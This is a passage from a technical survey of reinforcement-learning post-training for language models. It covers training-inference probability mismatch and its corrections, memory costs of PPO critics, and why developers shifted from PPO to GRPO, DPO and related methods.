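Here $c$ is the cap, and "sg" (stop-gradient) means that training treats the weight as a constant. If the cap is 1.2, a token with an advantage of 0.6 and a ratio of 1.5 still contributes with a weight of 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, whereas PPO would ignore it. The cap introduces a small bias and doesn't stop the policy from moving further on that token. MiniMax still used CISPO a year later, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

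### Two programs with different probabilities

Most training systems generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and update the model with another, such as FSDP. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The policy that writes the text is then not quite the policy that learns from it, even on a fresh batch. (The Adam discrepancy was an earlier case of software changing the updates unnoticed.)

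These differences are small on average, but in one GRPO run on Qwen3-1.7B, the largest gap in log-probability within a batch could reach about 1, so one program assigned a token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny rounding difference can also send a token to a different expert.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect with VeXact, a text generator whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with REINFORCE, making only one update per batch so that the model never trained on text from an older version of itself. When vLLM generated the text, the training reward reached 0.574 by step 280, then fell to 0.255, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29% to 7%. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 and accuracy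 to 53%. Only the generator differed, so this is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can make training collapse.

GRPO runs on the 1.7-billion-parameter model failed too. When the training program recomputed the old probabilities for the importance ratio, as is usual, the reward with vLLM fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps and eventually to nearly zero. Using vLLM's own probabilities instead avoided the total collapse, but the reward still dropped to about 0.4. With VeXact, the reward stayed near 0.93. During the early decline in the recomputed run, the estimated KL divergence between the old and new policies stayed almost flat, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem.

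The mismatch invalidates the proof that a baseline adds no bias to the gradient, as does a wrong sampling temperature. The resulting bias is small but can add up over hundreds of updates.

### Correcting the mismatch

One way to reduce the mismatch is to remove its sources. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several options, including matching the numerical routines, replaying the generator's choice of experts, and using the FP16 number format instead of BF16. FP16 has three more bits of precision, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller.

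The alternative is to accept the mismatch and reweight each token by

$$k = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{generate}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

This is right on average for each token, but a few huge ratios can dominate the update. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) therefore caps $k$ at a fixed value. IcePop instead ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a fixed limit treats tokens unequally. If $p$ is the training program's probability for a token and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, then

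$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the training program puts the odds of a token twice as high as the generator does. The ratio is 1.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1, but only 1.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. A fixed cap therefore mostly affects tokens about which the model was unsure. Their own method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), uses a cap of $1+\lambda(1-p)$, which is looser for uncertain tokens. (This λ is unrelated to the one in GAE.)

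They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school maths problems, with three seeds each, and tested them on five sets of maths problems. The table shows average accuracy for some of the methods.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
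| TIS | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS came first on all three models, but it led the runner-up by less than a point each time, and on DeepSeek-V2-Lite the lead was smaller than the variation between seeds. The rest of the ranking changes from model to model. GSPO came second on the largest model but did not improve the smallest. The uncorrected runs improved slightly instead of collapsing, so the experiment mostly measures accuracy, not protection against a late failure like the one after step 280.

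In ablations on the smallest model, a fixed cap of 1.13 cut accuracy to 8.9%, although it affected about the same share of tokens as CIS. Raising unusually small weights while keeping the cap cut accuracy to 6.0%. Both results are far worse than using no correction.

In the VeXact experiments, a different remedy came closest to the matched generator. It capped the token ratios and also rejected whole responses with a large total mismatch. The researchers followed earlier work in choosing the two thresholds and note that, without a matched reference, people mostly set them by trial and error.

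The best correction also depends on where the mismatch comes from. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes numerical differences, which stay roughly constant, from lag, which arises when the generator uses old parameters. It discusses score centering, which subtracts the average gradient that the mismatch would otherwise leave. Score centering alone worked best when the generator used low-precision numbers. Adding importance weights helped when the generator fell behind because it received new parameters only every 64 steps. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) tests further combinations of the two, so the best choice is far from settled.

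### Which choices matter in long runs

Khatri and colleagues at Meta studied many of these choices together, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Comparing methods after a short run can mislead, because a method that learns quickly may level off early. They therefore fitted a curve to each run:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R(C)$ is the success rate on held-out problems after an amount of computation $C$, and $R_0$ is the rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

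| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| GSPO or CISPO instead of DAPO's clipping | Much higher ceiling, with CISPO slightly ahead late in training |
| 32-bit numbers in the model's output layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Sending new parameters to the generators after every update | Similar ceiling, reached with much less computation |
| Dividing by the group's standard deviation, the batch's or neither | Little difference |

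The team combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted a curve to its performance over the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000, so the recipe is stable at that scale. The comparisons between individual choices are less certain because they used only maths problems and one 8-billion-parameter model, and the performance ceilings are extrapolated. The first comparisons stopped at about 4,000 GPU-hours because some variants became unstable beyond that.

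In Khatri's experiments, more precise arithmetic in a single layer raised the performance ceiling by nine points, while the much-debated division by the standard deviation hardly mattered. Yet Yu's team gained little from switching to FP16. Khatri's model had no experts, whereas in Yu's models, mismatches in which experts were used caused many of the largest errors. Better rounding reduces those mismatches but doesn't eliminate them.

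### How much know-how the switch removed

In ByteDance's experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, plain PPO scored about 5% on AIME 2024 because of its faulty critic, plain GRPO scored 30%, and DAPO reached 50%. With default settings, GRPO was therefore about 25 points better than PPO, but still 20 points short of what experts could get from it. These figures come from one model and one test, but the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. Leaving out the critic removed the mistake most likely to ruin a long-reasoning run, but many smaller ones remained.

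Some of those have nothing to do with the algorithm. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any reinforcement learning, averaged 38.2% on five maths tests when given only the question, but 0.0% when they added DeepSeek-R1's standard instructions. A team that uses the second prompt for its baseline can report a large improvement from training, even though much of it only restores performance that the instructions had suppressed.

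Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) documents such problems in training on one or a few GPUs. The first version of a search agent lost its entropy around step 30. In the next two versions, entropy rose out of control. Raising the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does, was not enough to stabilize the fourth. The fifth used Clip-Cov, which withholds updates from a small share of the tokens that reduce entropy most, and the swings in its entropy gradually shrank. In another case, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. One comparison on 36 test examples gave a different ranking when Verma extended it to 500.

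These are one author's runs, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. But none of the failures involved a critic, and anyone who had tried to reproduce PPO in 2022 would have recognized several of them.

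## Why did post-training pipelines move away from PPO?

Between 2023 and 2025, most developers that publish their methods stopped training a critic. PPO with a sound critic usually scores about as well as GRPO, so test scores alone don't explain the change. Developers mostly cite memory use and the effort of tuning, and the timing suggests several other causes.

### What developers report using

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about how they train their current models, so the table below describes post-training at companies and institutes that develop models openly and publish technical reports. Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining.

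| Model | Developer | Date | Algorithm | Critic trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | OpenAI | March 2022 | PPO | Yes |
| Llama 2-Chat | Meta | July 2023 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Yes |
| Qwen | Alibaba | September 2023 | PPO | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | May 2024 | GRPO | No |
| Llama 3 | Meta | July 2024 | Rejection sampling and DPO | No |
| Tülu 3 | Ai2 | November 2024 | DPO, then PPO | Yes |
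| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | December 2024 | DPO, then GRPO | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | GRPO | No |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | January 2025 | Policy gradient with a group-mean baseline | No |
| Tülu 3.1 | Ai2 | February 2025 | DPO, then GRPO | No |
| Seed1.5-Thinking | ByteDance | April 2025 | VAPO and DAPO | Yes, for VAPO |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | May 2025 | GRPO, later GSPO | No |
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | June 2025 | CISPO | No |
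| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | As for Kimi k1.5 | No |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | November 2025 | DPO, then a modified GRPO | No |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | February 2026 | GRPO | No |
| MiniMax-M2 series | MiniMax | 2026 | CISPO | No |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | 2026 | GRPO, then distillation | No |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | Mid-2026 | PPO with one attempt per task | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | August 2026 | As for GLM-5.2 | Yes |

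ByteDance never fully gave up the critic, and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) brought it back. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Zhipu trained earlier GLM models with GRPO and switched to PPO for GLM-5.2. A later article, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, reports that Zhipu used PPO again for GLM-5.3.

DeepSeek has kept GRPO but now uses it for less of the pipeline. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists in different domains with GRPO and then merging more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation. The merged model writes a response, and the specialists supply their own probabilities for every possible next token at each point. Training minimises

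$$\sum_i w_i\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. This gives the model feedback on every token, as a critic is supposed to do, without anyone having to predict a reward. It replaced a final round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, but it still depends on specialists that reinforcement learning has already trained.

### What happened to PPO in the open-source libraries

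The main libraries still include PPO. The comparison in Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the announcement of a major release of the TRL library, lists these methods:

| Library | Reinforcement learning methods | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | Yes |
| verl | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++, DAPO and others | No |
| OpenRLHF | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ | Yes |

PPO is no longer one of the main methods in the TRL library. In 2024 the maintainers deprecated the original PPO trainer in favour of a rewrite based on Huang's list of implementation details. When version 1.0 was released on 31 March 2026, the stable part of the library covered supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, DPO, RLOO and GRPO. The PPO trainer is now in the experimental part, where the maintainers do not promise to keep the interface unchanged.

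That is weak evidence about how well PPO works, because Hugging Face decides which methods become stable by comparing how much work they take to maintain with how much people use them. RLOO's stable status doesn't prove that it is popular, since its code matches GRPO's almost line for line and takes little extra work to maintain.

The default settings in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation also show how closely the surviving version follows the summarisation project of 2024. Responses have 53 tokens, β is 0.05, and a single λ of 0.95 applies to both the policy and the critic. In the documentation's test on that task, GPT-4o mini preferred the summaries of a 1-billion-parameter PPO model 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the supervised model. But anyone who lengthens the responses for maths problems without changing λ will be using the value that failed in Yuan's and DeepSeek's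 experiments. The trainer is also built for rewards from a neural network, so using a program that checks answers takes extra work.

### How much memory a critic takes

Memory is the easiest cause to quantify. Training with Adam in mixed precision commonly takes 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and four for each of Adam's two running averages. A critic with 7 billion parameters therefore needs

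$$7\times10^9 \times 16 \text{ bytes} = 112 \text{ GB}.$$

A frozen model of the same size needs memory only for its weights, which take up 14 GB at two bytes each. The critic therefore takes as much memory as the policy and eight times as much as the reward model or the reference model.

| Memory in GB, 7-billion-parameter models | Policy | Critic | Reward model | Reference model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
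| PPO with a learned reward model | 112 | 112 | 14 | 14 | 252 |
| GRPO with a learned reward model | 112 | – | 14 | 14 | 140 |
| PPO with an answer checker and no KL penalty | 112 | 112 | – | – | 224 |
| GRPO with an answer checker and no KL penalty | 112 | – | – | – | 112 |
| DPO | 112 | – | – | 14 | 126 |

These totals exclude the memory needed to generate text and to store intermediate results during training, which can be large. Removing the critic cuts the total by 44% if the pipeline uses a learned reward model and by half if it uses an answer checker.

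The memory a critic needs can determine which models a small team is able to train. A machine with eight 80-GB graphics processors has 640 GB of memory. Training a 32-billion-parameter policy takes 512 GB, which leaves 128 GB for everything else. Adding a critic of the same size would bring the total to 1,024 GB, more than the machine has.

DeepSeek gave memory as a reason for GRPO in both the DeepSeekMath and R1 papers, which is direct evidence that it mattered. But memory never made PPO impossible to use. OpenAI's critic for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT had 6 billion parameters, so by the same arithmetic it added 96 GB to the policy's 2,800 GB, or about 3%. Large companies can also pay for a full-sized critic when they expect it to help, as Zhipu did. I expect memory explains the choices of universities and small companies better than those of the largest developers.

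### DPO removed online training altogether

Direct preference optimisation was the earlier way out of PPO. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023, a year before GRPO, and it starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. Since the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$, one can solve for the reward:

$$R(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

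where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The constant cancels, which leaves a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference model:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

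Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowered the log-probability of the rejected response by 3. The difference in implied reward is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance that a labeller would choose the preferred response. The size of the next update is proportional to the remaining 38%.

The survey by Liu and colleagues calls this a one-stage method because it doesn't require training a reward model first. It also needs no critic and no text generation during training. But the policy learns from a fixed set of responses and gets no feedback on the new ones it would write. Developers can partly make up for this by collecting fresh comparisons between rounds, as Meta did over six rounds for Llama 3.

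The clearest direct evidence for this cause is in Meta's report on Llama 3. Meta had tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. However, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found that a well-tuned PPO performed better than DPO on every task it tested.

DPO explains only part of the move away from PPO. Ai2 trained Tülu 3 with DPO and then PPO, while Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 with DPO and then GRPO. Both wanted a later stage in which the model learned from its own attempts, and for that stage developers still had to choose between PPO's critic and GRPO's comparison of responses within a group.

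### Tuning effort

Shan and colleagues attribute PPO's decline to the difficulty and expense of training an accurate critic. This is their expert opinion, not a survey of developers, but DeepSeek also cited the cost of tuning PPO as a reason to prefer GRPO. Both groups were promoting their own methods, so the failed runs in other teams' experiments are more independent evidence that the difficulty was real.

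Ai2's switch shows how hard it is to separate the effect of an algorithm from the effect of tuning. Tülu 3.1 differs from Tülu 3 only in its final stage, where Ai2 replaced PPO with GRPO and tuned the settings further. The results improved considerably, but the improvement may owe as much to the extra tuning as to the new algorithm.

Training a critic still takes a lot of work in 2026. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) describes SAO, the method behind GLM-5.2. SAO pre-trains the critic on a large set of examples, updates it twice for every policy update, and freezes its attention layers because they produced very large gradients. When the model uses tools, SAO also skips the tools' output when calculating advantages, so each one-step error runs from the end of one action to the start of the next.

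Some of these measures mattered a lot in their maths experiments. Updating the critic only once lowered accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, from 74.8% to 69.8%. Training the critic's attention layers lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 97.3% to 90.6%, though it hardly affected BeyondAIME. Teams that use GRPO don't have to make these decisions.

In its Kimi k1.5 report, Moonshot gave a different reason for leaving out the critic. An accurate critic would penalise a wrong step even if the model later corrected it, and Moonshot wanted the model to learn from making and correcting mistakes. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if a wrong step lowers the chance of success, a group comparison also makes that step less likely on average, only with more noise.

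### Answer checkers and repeated sampling

The shift from learned reward models to verifiable rewards made the critic's overhead more noticeable. The critic had been one of three networks needed besides the policy, along with the reward model and the reference model, but it is the only one left when an answer checker supplies the reward and there is no KL penalty.

The shift also removed the reward model, which OpenAI's teams had copied to create the critic, so pre-training the critic separately is more important. *DeepSeek-V4* drops conventional reward models even for tasks that no program can check. For those tasks, the policy itself judges responses against written criteria, and training improves its judging along with its other skills.

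These effects are plausible, but using verifiable rewards didn't require dropping the critic. Ai2 used PPO with answer checkers for Tülu 3, and DeepSeekMath used GRPO with a learned reward model. The main evidence for this cause is that GRPO and answer checkers spread at the same time, in 2024 and 2025.

Many teams were already sampling several responses per prompt. Meta did this for Llama 2 to pick the best response for fine-tuning, and developers often sample a problem repeatedly to check whether it is too easy or too hard. If a pipeline already generates 16 responses to each prompt, their mean reward can serve as a baseline with almost no extra computation. Repeated sampling can also help methods that use a critic, as it did for VAPO. Already having several responses made GRPO convenient, though again, that may not be why developers chose it.

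### The influence of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025 with open weights and a description of its training. Teams that copied the recipe had a known result to aim for, and at the time no PPO recipe for long reasoning came with one. Ai2 released its GRPO version of Tülu the following month, and Hugging Face says GRPO and similar methods shifted the field's focus.

But imitation of R1 cannot have started the move. DeepSeek had already used GRPO for DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, and Alibaba had used it for Qwen2.5 in December. Moonshot published Kimi k1.5 at almost the same time as R1, so R1's success did not influence its decision to leave out the critic. R1 probably sped up a change that was already under way, but the evidence for that is only the order of events.

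### Why long agent tasks weaken the case for groups

Drawing many responses takes little compute when each one is a short maths solution. But an agent that repairs software may run commands and tests over hundreds of turns, and every extra attempt takes a similar amount of compute. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, PPO with small batches matched GRPO with much larger ones on such tasks.

Groups also cause delays, because GRPO can't calculate advantages until the slowest attempt in the group has finished. If attempts take 30 minutes on average and their durations follow an exponential distribution, the slowest of eight takes about 82 minutes on average. Each attempt then waits about 52 minutes on average before the policy can learn from it.

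Asynchronous training avoids leaving processors idle by updating the policy while other attempts are still running, but finished attempts then go out of date as they wait for the rest of their group. If the policy updates every five minutes, the average attempt in the example falls about ten updates further behind during that wait. Hou and colleagues therefore use one attempt per task and train on it as soon as it finishes. A batch of 128 attempts then covers 128 tasks, compared with 16 tasks of eight attempts each in their GRPO runs.

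With only one attempt per prompt, there is no group mean to use as a baseline. When Hou's team instead used an average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 79.8%, compared with 97.3% for SAO with its critic. The critic also helped when the goal changed during training. In a simulated writing task, the team changed which style earned a reward, and the policy adapted faster with a critic than with a running average, which still reflected the old style.

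Most of SAO's gain over GRPO on AIME 2025 came from stricter clipping. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps and reached 84.2%. Adding SAO's clipping, which ignores every token whose probability has changed too much in either direction since the model wrote it, raised the score to 93.5%. Single attempts and the critic together account for the last 3.8 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO with the stricter clipping scored 27.0%. *GLM-5* (2026) shows that Zhipu was already using asynchronous training and this clipping rule before GLM-5.2.

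Very long tasks further complicate group comparison. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes another part of GLM-5.2's training, in which an agent that is running out of context writes a summary of its work and continues from that. This splits one attempt into several pieces, each starting from a different summary. A critic can estimate the chance of success from each summary, while a group comparison gives every piece the same credit. Attempts also vary more in length, so waiting for a group to finish takes longer. However, the critic needs a lot of memory. In the paper's experiments it started as a copy of the policy, which for the 106-billion-parameter model means about 1.7 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. Other projects have combined summaries with GRPO, so group comparison is still possible when attempts are split, though it is cruder.

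How much a critic helps on agent tasks also depends on how well developers train it. *Li²SAO* (2026) notes that SAO relies on a pre-trained critic that its developers have not released. A reproduction without that critic did worse than GRPO on single-turn reasoning and better on agent tasks with many turns, but it lagged well behind GRPO early in training. The paper proposes starting with group comparisons, using them to train the critic as well, and switching to single attempts once the critic is good enough.

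Not all agent developers have followed Zhipu. MiniMax kept CISPO for its M2 models, and DeepSeek kept GRPO for V4's specialists and built a system to train on texts of up to a million tokens. That system records each token as the model writes it, so an interrupted attempt can resume where it stopped. DeepSeek can also run hundreds of thousands of isolated test environments at once, which makes repeated attempts more practical for it than for most teams.
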